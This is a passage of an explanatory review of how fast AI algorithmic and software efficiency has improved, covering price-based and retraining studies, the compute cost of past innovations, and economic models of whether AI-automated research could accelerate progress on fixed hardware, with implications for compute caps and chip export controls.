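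The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, used the same approach on models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The weighted average across capability levels was 60× per year, the median was 16×, and the estimate for one level was 30,000×. The final judgment in the analysis was about 20× per year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

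MIRI distinguishes this "catch-up" rate, which measures how quickly others can match an existing result, from progress at the frontier. Catch-up may well be faster, because followers know that the result is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. A high catch-up rate therefore doesn't mean that leading developers could progress equally fast on fixed hardware.

A single comparison over a longer period gives a lower figure. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 in 2020, but scores much higher on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Using the relation between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models, Epoch AI calculates that training efficiency improved 2 to 5 times a year.

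### What falling prices show

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, started from prices, which companies do publish. They collected the cheapest available prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the amount of text that each model read and wrote during a benchmark. This matters for reasoning models, which may charge less per word but use many more words. The regression then resembles the earlier ones:

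ln(price) = a + b × ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) + c × t

where y is again the benchmark score. If c is negative, the price of a given score falls by a factor of e^(−c) each year.

Prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year among models that offered the best value when they appeared. Competition and cheaper chips caused some of that decline. To exclude the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can run these models, so none can charge much more than the cost of the hardware. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price for these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware costs fell about 30% a year, and after removing that effect, the decline was 3.2-fold a year. On a test of competition mathematics, the result was 3.3-fold.

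The figure of about 3 depends on which models are in the sample. With all open-weight models included, the adjusted gain on GPQA-Diamond was a factor of 0.85, so efficiency got slightly worse. The best-value models of all kinds gained 8.2-fold a year in mathematics. The software engineering data were so sparse that the interval included no progress. Prices also fell faster for better models. Before adjusting for hardware, they fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

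These are gains in inference. They let the owner of a fixed number of chips serve more users or run more AI agents, so they matter for chip controls. They don't directly show how much compute a developer needs to train a model.

### Estimates published in 2026

In February 2026, Ho reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI and settled on the best guess cited earlier, 10 times a year, which covers all training, including post-training. Ho admitted the number might change from one day to the next. The list of studies on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page includes no later estimate of the rate.

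In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gave a much lower estimate, about 2.5 times a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. It pools four estimates but relies mainly on the price study, because the paper is about how many AI researchers a company could run on a fixed stock of chips. It finds that the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI could speed up its own development without more hardware, more than all other inputs combined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study.

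The main estimates compare as follows:

| Source | What the estimate measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | – |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training language models, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, regression | Training, mostly pre-training | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct comparison | Training, mostly pre-training | 10 | 2–400 |
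| MIRI, direct comparison | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | – |
| Mertens and colleagues | Training, progress shared by all developers | 3.5 | – |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Inference with open-weight models, 2024–2025 | 3 | 1.4–7.9 |
| Ho for Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10 | 2–50 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Mostly inference | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

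### Byrnes's critique

Several of these figures are close to 3, but Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the agreement is a coincidence. The essay examines Epoch AI's eight-month halving time, the threefold yearly gain in *The Price of Progress*, and a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Byrnes, who has never trained a language model and asked readers for corrections, thinks that each describes something different.

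In Byrnes's account, the core learning algorithm has improved surprisingly little. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was a huge advance when it replaced earlier designs in 2017 and 2018. Byrnes estimates that better designs and training procedures have since improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He had put the factor at 3 to 5 in the first version of the essay, but raised it after commenters pointed out missing techniques. He also put methods that let models handle long texts in a separate category, because nobody seems to have measured their value.

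Byrnes attributes most of Epoch AI's threefold rate to the growth of training runs. If the Transformer's advantage over its predecessor were ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018, developers who adopted it in 2018 and then only added chips would seem to have gained another factor of 10 from software without changing their algorithm. Experiments that retrain old and new designs support this explanation. The extra gain is real for a developer whose compute keeps growing, but it would stop if compute stopped growing.

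Byrnes calculates that Amodei's figure of fourfold a year would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years, which he finds implausible. Double counting may explain the high figure. When a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity that it can use may drop from 60% to 40% until engineers restore it. Someone who counts both the additional chips and the engineers' work as gains counts the same increase twice.

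This objection is weaker than it looks because Amodei cited a 2020 estimate of 1.68 times a year and said that progress had probably sped up since. If the rate rose steadily from 1.68 to 4 over the seven years, the total gain would be about 800-fold. That is much less than 16,000 but far more than Byrnes's factor of 10 for core algorithms, so most of the gain would have to come from data, engineering or other sources.

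Byrnes checks the argument against nanochat, a small language model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, but training it costs $73 instead of about $43,000. The roughly 600-fold saving over seven years could consist of

- 6-fold from cheaper hardware,
- 5-fold from better learning algorithms,
- 2.5-fold from engineering that makes better use of the chips, and
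- 8-fold from better training data.

The split is a guess that Byrnes did not test. If it is right, everything except hardware improved 100-fold, or by a factor of 1.9 a year. Without the better data, the factor would be 1.4 a year.

### Data and distillation

Ho largely accepts that much of the measured progress comes from data, and so prefers the term "software progress". If efficiency improved 10 times a year, it would have risen about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and Ho doubts that changes in model design can explain so much. Developers have replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered text, material written by experts and text generated by other models. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

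Whether a gain comes from data or algorithms matters little for a compute threshold, but it does affect how quickly the gain spreads. Rivals can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, but to get the data they have to pay their own experts or find another way.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes efficiency gains harder to measure. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train. This implies a 33-fold efficiency gain only if we leave out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. If the largest existing model took 10^25 FLOP, distillation can bring models trained with less compute closer to its performance, but it doesn't let anyone build a better model with 10^25 FLOP.

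Byrnes suspects that distillation explains most of the threefold inference gain in *The Price of Progress*. Gundlach and colleagues also mention distillation as a possible reason why prices fell fastest for the most capable models. If so, that rate depends on someone continuing to train larger models for others to distill.

The best evidence that distillation doesn't explain the whole trend comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues, who left known distilled models out of their main estimate and still found a sixfold yearly gain. When they put those models back, the gain was about fivefold. However, companies often don't say how they trained a model, so the main estimate may still include some distilled models. For example, OpenAI may have distilled its reasoning model o3 partly from GPT-4.5.

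### Measurement problems peculiar to AI

Researchers who study solvers know exactly how long their programs ran, but those who study AI models often have to guess how much computation training used, because many leading companies no longer publish the number of parameters or the amount of training text. Researchers can estimate the missing figures or exclude the models, but excluding them gives more weight to companies that publish. This is why the slope in the *Rosetta Stone* study depends entirely on twelve models from Meta.

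Post-training makes estimates of F less reliable. Companies publish very little about how much compute post-training takes, so most estimates cover little more than pre-training. If a company moves compute from pre-training to post-training, its next model will seem more efficient than it is. The data are also too poor to measure real improvements in post-training. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that early reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests as much as using about ten times more training compute would have. A study limited to pre-training would miss this gain.

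Reasoning models do better partly because they use more compute when answering. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA-Diamond improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant. A regression that includes only training compute would count the gains from this extra compute as better training.

Benchmark scores may overstate what models can do, because questions can leak into the training data (contamination) and companies can train specifically for tests they expect to report. Solvers are similarly tuned to public libraries, but a solver that finds the best plan has solved the problem, whereas a language model may have memorized the answer. To look for such effects, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared benchmarks that major companies report with others that they do not. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equivalent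 to two or three months of progress. The difference could have been due to chance, and the test could not detect training that improves scores on all benchmarks but not performance in ordinary use.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the scores that good developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. With 10^24 FLOP, the attainable score was 54% on hard mathematics problems and 83% on an instruction-following test. The study used about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly evaluated models from 2022 to 2026, and checked for shifts in the mathematics scores that contamination might explain. Repeating such measurements could show when the attainable score at fixed compute changes, without relying on a few record-setting models.

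Samples that large are possible only because they include thousands of small models and variants. Few companies train models near the frontier, and each releases only a few a year. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index grew out of the *Rosetta Stone* study. In November 2026 Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method, partly to estimate uncertainty better, according to its *Publications* page. Better statistics can describe the uncertainty more accurately, but finding out how well GPT-4's training methods would have worked with ten times the compute would require training that model.

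## Experiments that retrain old and new model designs

Very small models, unlike GPT-4, are cheap to retrain. A researcher can take a model design from 2012 and one from 2023, train both on the same text, and measure how much compute each needs to reach the same loss (the prediction error on text left out of the training data). This is the closest AI equivalent to running a 1991 solver and its successors on one computer. The main drawback is that most of these experiments used less than 10^20 FLOP per model, millions of times less than the largest training runs.

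### Two large changes in language models

Before 2017, many leading language models were long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size. Details from much earlier tend to fade, and the computer has to finish each word before starting the next. A Transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare each word directly with earlier ones. During training, it can process all the words in a passage at once.

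The second change concerned how to divide compute between model size and data. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most additional compute into size. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that size and data should grow about equally, with roughly 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. With 10^23 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, while the DeepMind rule, known as Chinchilla after the team's model, gives about 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens.

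### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the regression by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies for 2012 to 2023. They started with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which all the versions could achieve. Researchers call this an ablation experiment. The gains from the newer components were small:

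| Newer component | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent for adjusting parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the 2017 method | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, the function applied inside each layer | 1.17 |
| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

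Multiplying such factors exaggerates the total. When the team reverted four components together to approximate the original Transformer, the modern design was only 1.33 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate factors gives 3.55. Developers adapt the parts of a design to each other, so an old part may do worse in a new model than it did in the older design. The 1.33 figure is uncertain. It comes from curves fitted to many runs, whereas comparing individual runs gives 2.7.

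Going from an LSTM to the modern Transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain at this scale, compared with 21.7-fold from multiplying the separate factors. (The first version of the paper gave 6.3, the figure Ho cites.) The ablations leave out some innovations, but Gundlach and colleagues estimated from other research that these would add less than a factor of 10. The total would then be under 100, far below 22,000.

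### Curves with different slopes

The explanation they propose is that some gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 20 and 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the lowest loss that each design reached with a given amount of compute, C:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

L is the loss, and 1.9 is the part that no amount of compute would remove. On a graph with logarithmic axes, both curves are straight lines, and the Transformer's is steeper. Setting the right-hand sides equal gives the compute that an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with C. Dividing that by C gives the efficiency factor:

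A = 9.4 × 10^(−6) × C^0.388

The exponent is 0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1, so A rises about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. If the two slopes were the same, the exponent would be zero and A would be constant. A is 15 for a Transformer trained with 10^16 FLOP and about 3,200 for one trained with 10^22 FLOP. The modern Transformer and the 2017-style one have nearly the same slope (0.093 and 0.089), so the modern one's advantage grows by only about 11% per tenfold increase in compute.

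The gain from switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's also depends on scale, though it doesn't follow a simple power law. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute Kaplan's rule wastes by assuming the DeepMind team's formula for the loss is correct, rather than by training models. Their equation gives almost no waste at 10^19 FLOP, within the range where Kaplan's team had worked, but a factor of about 3.4 at 10^22 and 7 at 10^23. A developer who kept training runs small could therefore have followed Kaplan's rule without wasting much compute.

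Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to the compute that leading models used in 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of about 350, or 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale for gains that multiply. The first version of the paper put the total at 6,930. The current estimate is 6.5 times lower than 22,000, and better data and many minor innovations may explain the difference.

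The result is very different for small models. At 10^16 FLOP (about half a minute of work for one A100 chip at full speed), algorithms improved only about 20-fold over a decade, while hardware improved about 32-fold.

Gains like these can make a company that only scales up its models appear to be inventing better methods. According to Gundlach and colleagues, if a company trains a larger Transformer every year with the same methods, its efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. Only the comparison with the ordinary Transformer shows what a developer with a fixed budget can expect from those methods, which is no improvement from year to year.

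### How reliable the curves are

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho objects that the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to about 10^23. Over that range, a small error in slope can greatly change the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. This changed their estimate of the total gain from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold. The LSTM-to-Transformer and Chinchilla changes made up most of the gain in every case, so the finding about where the gains came from is more reliable than the total.

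The old design may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues first used the settings recommended for LSTMs for dropout, a standard technique to reduce memorization of the training data. Turning dropout off lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Other untried settings might lower it further, and could even change the slope.

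Earlier evidence on slopes is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models that also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs. But a 2022 comparison that included Transformers and LSTM-Transformer hybrids found little difference in how their performance improved with more data.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, show how much a weak baseline can distort such tests. Developers of new optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, had often claimed to train models up to twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues doubled the speed of a widely copied AdamW setup by changing only its learning rate. After tuning all the methods with equal care, they found that the best new optimizers were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at 100 million parameters and only 1.1 times at 1.2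 billion. A test on small models would therefore overstate the gain for large ones.

Filtering training data may also become less useful. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), keeping only high-quality text helps when compute is limited, but with enough compute and a limited supply of text, it is best not to filter at all.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that this design roughly doubles efficiency at any scale. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage* and found that its advantage over ordinary "dense" models grows with compute. Their formula predicted an efficiency gain of more than sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP. To check it, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token and a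 dense model with 6.1 billion, both on a trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. These runs were around 100,000 times larger than the ones behind the LSTM curves, so they are much stronger evidence that some gains grow with scale.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts innovations by whether someone with little compute can benefit from them. Compute-independent innovations give similar gains at low and high compute, while compute-dependent ones help little or even hurt performance at low compute and become valuable only in larger runs.

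The researchers classified seven innovations mainly using published results, then tested five of them on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. The efficiency factor is the number of steps the unmodified model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model needed.

| Advance | Class | Factor from published results | Test, 50 million parameters | Test, 110 million parameters |
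|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.7 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three combined | Independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

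Sparse attention compares each word with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention saves memory when the trained model is used. Both made the smaller model less efficient and barely changed the larger one's efficiency. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic but moves less data within the chip, which cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that progress would continue if compute were frozen, but that the largest advances depend on scale. Josephson, a member of the team, guesses in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent advances account for about 99% of the cumulative gain.

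The tests support this only weakly. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent advances fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model slightly more than doubled in size. If that decline continued, little of the gain would remain at the frontier, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. One result in the other group is also inconsistent with the team's own definition. In the larger model, sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the unmodified version (3.418 against 3.542), which should give a factor of at least 1, but the reported factor is 0.96. Full training would have taken about 600,000 steps, twelve times as many as the team's budget allowed, and the tests left out the two advances with the largest estimated gains.

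The estimates for those two come from comparisons that were not designed for this purpose. The lower figure for the Transformer, for example, is based on a 2017 translation system that took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, compared with 7.7 × 10^19 for an earlier system of similar quality. The two systems may have differed in many other ways. Dividing innovations into two classes also hides differences of degree, and an advance can fall into either class depending on which two scales a researcher compares.

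### Retraining with old and new data

The experiments so far changed the model and kept the data fixed. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, describes an experiment that changed both, much like the one that ran old and new SAT solvers on old and new computers. The researchers took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations from scratch, with up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Since loss isn't comparable across collections of text, they compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

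At 10^19 FLOP, training on the 2025 data took 12 times less compute than training on the 2019 data to reach the same score, and the 2025 recipe took 3.7 times less than the 2019 one. Changing both improved efficiency about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The researchers describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. That may be true of the scores, but the compute savings clearly don't multiply, since that would give a 44-fold gain.

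The choice of tests favors some datasets over others. Models trained on the 2020 collection, the Pile, scored much lower than those trained on the 2019 one, probably because the Pile's patents, legal opinions and computer code were little help with general multiple-choice questions. Small models also have little capacity to spare for useless text, so they may gain more from careful selection than large models do, which fits the finding on data filtering. The experiment did not include text written by experts or generated by other models, so it leaves out some of the most expensive recent improvements.

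### What someone with little compute can gain

Three of these studies give a rate of progress for small, fixed amounts of compute. The middle row comes from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses figures from the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues.

| Training compute | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | About a decade | 20 | 35% |
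| 10^18 FLOP | 2017–2025 | 155 | 88% |
| 10^19 FLOP, including better data | 2019–2025 | 15 | 57% |

All three rates are well below the regression estimate of a threefold yearly gain (200%) for language models in general. The first two depend heavily on the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which a developer can make only once. The rate in the last row covers a period after that switch and is probably the best guide to what someone with about nine hours on a single A100 could have gained in recent years. That rate is higher than the 30% a year that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives for core learning algorithms, mostly because it includes gains from better data.

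A developer limited to a small compute budget can therefore expect slower progress than the published trends suggest. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on the size of training runs would remain more effective than people had assumed from a threefold yearly fall in compute requirements. This applies less to a generous cap, because a developer with 10^24 FLOP already has nearly all the measured benefits of Transformers, Chinchilla scaling and mixture-of-experts designs. A cap at that level would only stop those benefits from growing.

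The retraining studies also leave out post-training, which has driven much of the recent progress. Ho notes that models improved over the year before the Epoch AI essay without much growth in training compute, and scale-dependent designs cannot explain that improvement. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning, the technique behind reasoning models, also depends on scale. It works by rewarding correct answers, so the model must already get some right, and small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. Nobody has measured how the efficiency gain varies with compute. If Forethought is right, a developer with little compute would get much less out of reinforcement learning and would have to rely more on distilling a larger model.

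## Whether algorithmic research itself needs large amounts of compute

A developer with few chips gains less from designs such as the Transformer than one with many. It may also find fewer new designs, because researchers need compute to run experiments. If this second effect is strong, limits on hardware slow software progress too, and compute thresholds and chip controls remain more effective than the published efficiency trends suggest. If it is weak, a rival with a modest stock of chips can keep producing better algorithms for years.

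### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett tested the idea by looking up what past discoveries had cost. The catalog covers 36 pre-training innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each one, Barnett went back to the original research paper, added up the FLOP of all the models trained for it, and noted the combined speed of the chips. Some examples are:

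| Innovation | Year | Total FLOP | Hardware (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 2016 | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's training over many chips | 2020 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second, so one running at full speed could repeat all the original Transformer experiments in about 11 hours. ZeRO needed a large cluster but hardly any total computation. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible FLOP to develop. Many of these do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so their developers only had to run a few steps rather than train whole models.

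Barnett found that capping total operations at GPT-2's training compute would have allowed about half of the innovations, as would limiting researchers to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. By the same reasoning, US export controls probably don't slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough chips for this kind of research.

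Algorithmic research is using more compute over time, however. Among innovations that used more than negligible FLOP, total operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. Hardware capacity roughly doubled each year, while the computation that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and a cap of eight H100s would exclude far more than half of innovations. But researchers with big clusters may use them because they have them, and the catalog cannot show how much compute they needed.

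The main weakness of Barnett's figures is that they include only successes. If nine out of ten ideas fail and each takes as much compute to test as the one that works, an innovation takes ten times the compute its paper reports. The unreported compute may be large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Barnett's figures are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, since researchers short of chips would run smaller tests and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

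The catalog also leaves out post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It gives every innovation the same weight, even though half of them could have produced nearly all of the efficiency gain or very little. The Transformer, at least, would have fit easily under either cap.

### Finding an idea and confirming it

Josephson draws the opposite conclusion from the same history, arguing that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, so hardware controls would delay the next ones. In the paper behind that essay, Sanderson and colleagues are more cautious, noting that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent advances in small experiments. Barnett's figure for the Transformer is consistent with this.

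Compute seems to matter more for finding out whether an idea is worth using than for having it. For example, the inventor of multi-query attention tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and its value became clear only as models grew. Small tests can also overstate an improvement, as with the new optimizers whose advantage shrank from 1.4-fold to 1.1-fold in larger models. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and described many innovations that look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Ho also thinks reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, even if someone had thought of it then.

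A developer with few chips could therefore generate many candidate algorithms but would have trouble identifying which ones work in a large model. Developers with more chips solve part of this problem when they publish their methods. A compute cap on all developers would remove that help, whereas export controls on one country leave it in place.

### A growth equation for research

Economists describe the process with an equation in which research raises efficiency while further ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this form:

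increase in A per year = θ × A^φ × R^λ

A is the efficiency factor, R is the research input and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times the research input to double the pace. The exponent φ represents the effect of past progress on new progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = θ × A^(φ−1) × R^λ

If φ is below 1, a research team of constant size achieves smaller and smaller percentage gains as A rises. So far, companies have made up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips.

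Now suppose that AI systems can do the researchers' work. When efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many of these systems on the same chips. R then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). Progress accelerates without any new hardware if

φ + λ > 1

With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, the growth rate doubles by the time efficiency has risen 16-fold. If λ is 0.25 instead, the growth rate halves over the same rise and gradually falls toward zero.

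As long as φ is below 1, the condition is equivalent to λ ÷ (1 − φ) > 1. This ratio, the return to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. When both have been growing steadily, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each has tripled every year, which gives a return of exactly 1, the threshold.

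The estimated return on research input depends heavily on the rate of software progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, and research input still triples, the return is ln(10) ÷ ln(3), or 2.1. At the 1.57-fold yearly gain measured by retraining small models on old and new data, it is only 0.4. Ho notes that analyses of self-improvement usually attribute all measured progress to research, although some of it came from training larger models with scale-dependent methods. Correcting for this lowers the return, but using a faster rate of progress raises it. Ho is unsure of the net effect.

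### Whether researchers can replace chips

The equation treats research input as one quantity, but it combines labor, L, from people or AI systems with the compute used for experiments, K. A common way to combine them is

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, more labor can make up for a lack of compute. If it is below 1, the two complement each other, and extra labor eventually achieves almost nothing without more experiments. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

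The following table starts with K = L = 1 and then increases only the labor. The figures show how many times larger the research input becomes:

| σ | 100 times the labor | 1 million times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | No limit |

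It makes little difference whether σ is 0.83 or 1 with 100 times the labor, but with a million times the labor, research input rises to 24 times its starting level if σ is 0.83 and 1,000 times if σ is 1. It is hard to tell which value is right using data from companies whose mix of researchers and chips has varied much less than this.

Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for lasting acceleration on fixed hardware in each case. If σ is above 1, the earlier condition, φ + λ > 1, still applies. If σ equals 1, only labor's share of the research counts, and with equal weights on labor and compute the condition becomes φ + λ/2 > 1. If σ is below 1, the condition is φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because progress would then speed up even with a constant human workforce and no help from AI. A σ slightly below 1 would still allow a large temporary speed-up before the ceiling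 took effect.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does not model experimental compute, so its results show when AI labor could replace human labor, but not whether a shortage of experiments would still stop the process.

### Forethought and Epoch AI on the ceiling

Epoch AI argued in early 2025 that compute would probably stop a software-only acceleration early. It cited a study of American manufacturing that estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at about 0.7. At that value, even unlimited AI labor would make software progress only about six times as fast.

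Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes the comparison with factories. The manufacturing studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates of σ over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies reorganize production around whichever input is plentiful. Forethought's preferred range for σ is about 0.83 to 1, in which compute would not hold research back much until labor had grown about 100,000-fold. Forethought's earlier report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), argued that AI feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns, and assumed σ = 1.

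The preferred range depends largely on a judgment that a speed limit below about 30 is implausible. Forethought reasons that an enormous workforce could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop them early. That is credible for a speed-up of a few times, but there is no evidence on how far these gains would go. Forethought presents the analysis as a rough note.

A better argument is that the scarce input is experiments, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Someone could object that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and better algorithms do not increase the number of those. Forethought replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of these near-frontier experiments over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster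 than the total supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. Josephson answers that leading companies now run "small" experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. This would explain how progress continued without near-frontier experiments, but it also means that a cap of eight H100s would hurt algorithmic research.

### Two estimates from the same four companies

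Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with estimates of staff, wages, compute and compute prices. If a company can easily replace researchers with chips, it should shift its spending toward compute when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. The slope of that response gives σ:

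ln(K ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labor good substitutes. They then assumed that what matters is the number of near-frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by the compute of the company's training runs. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

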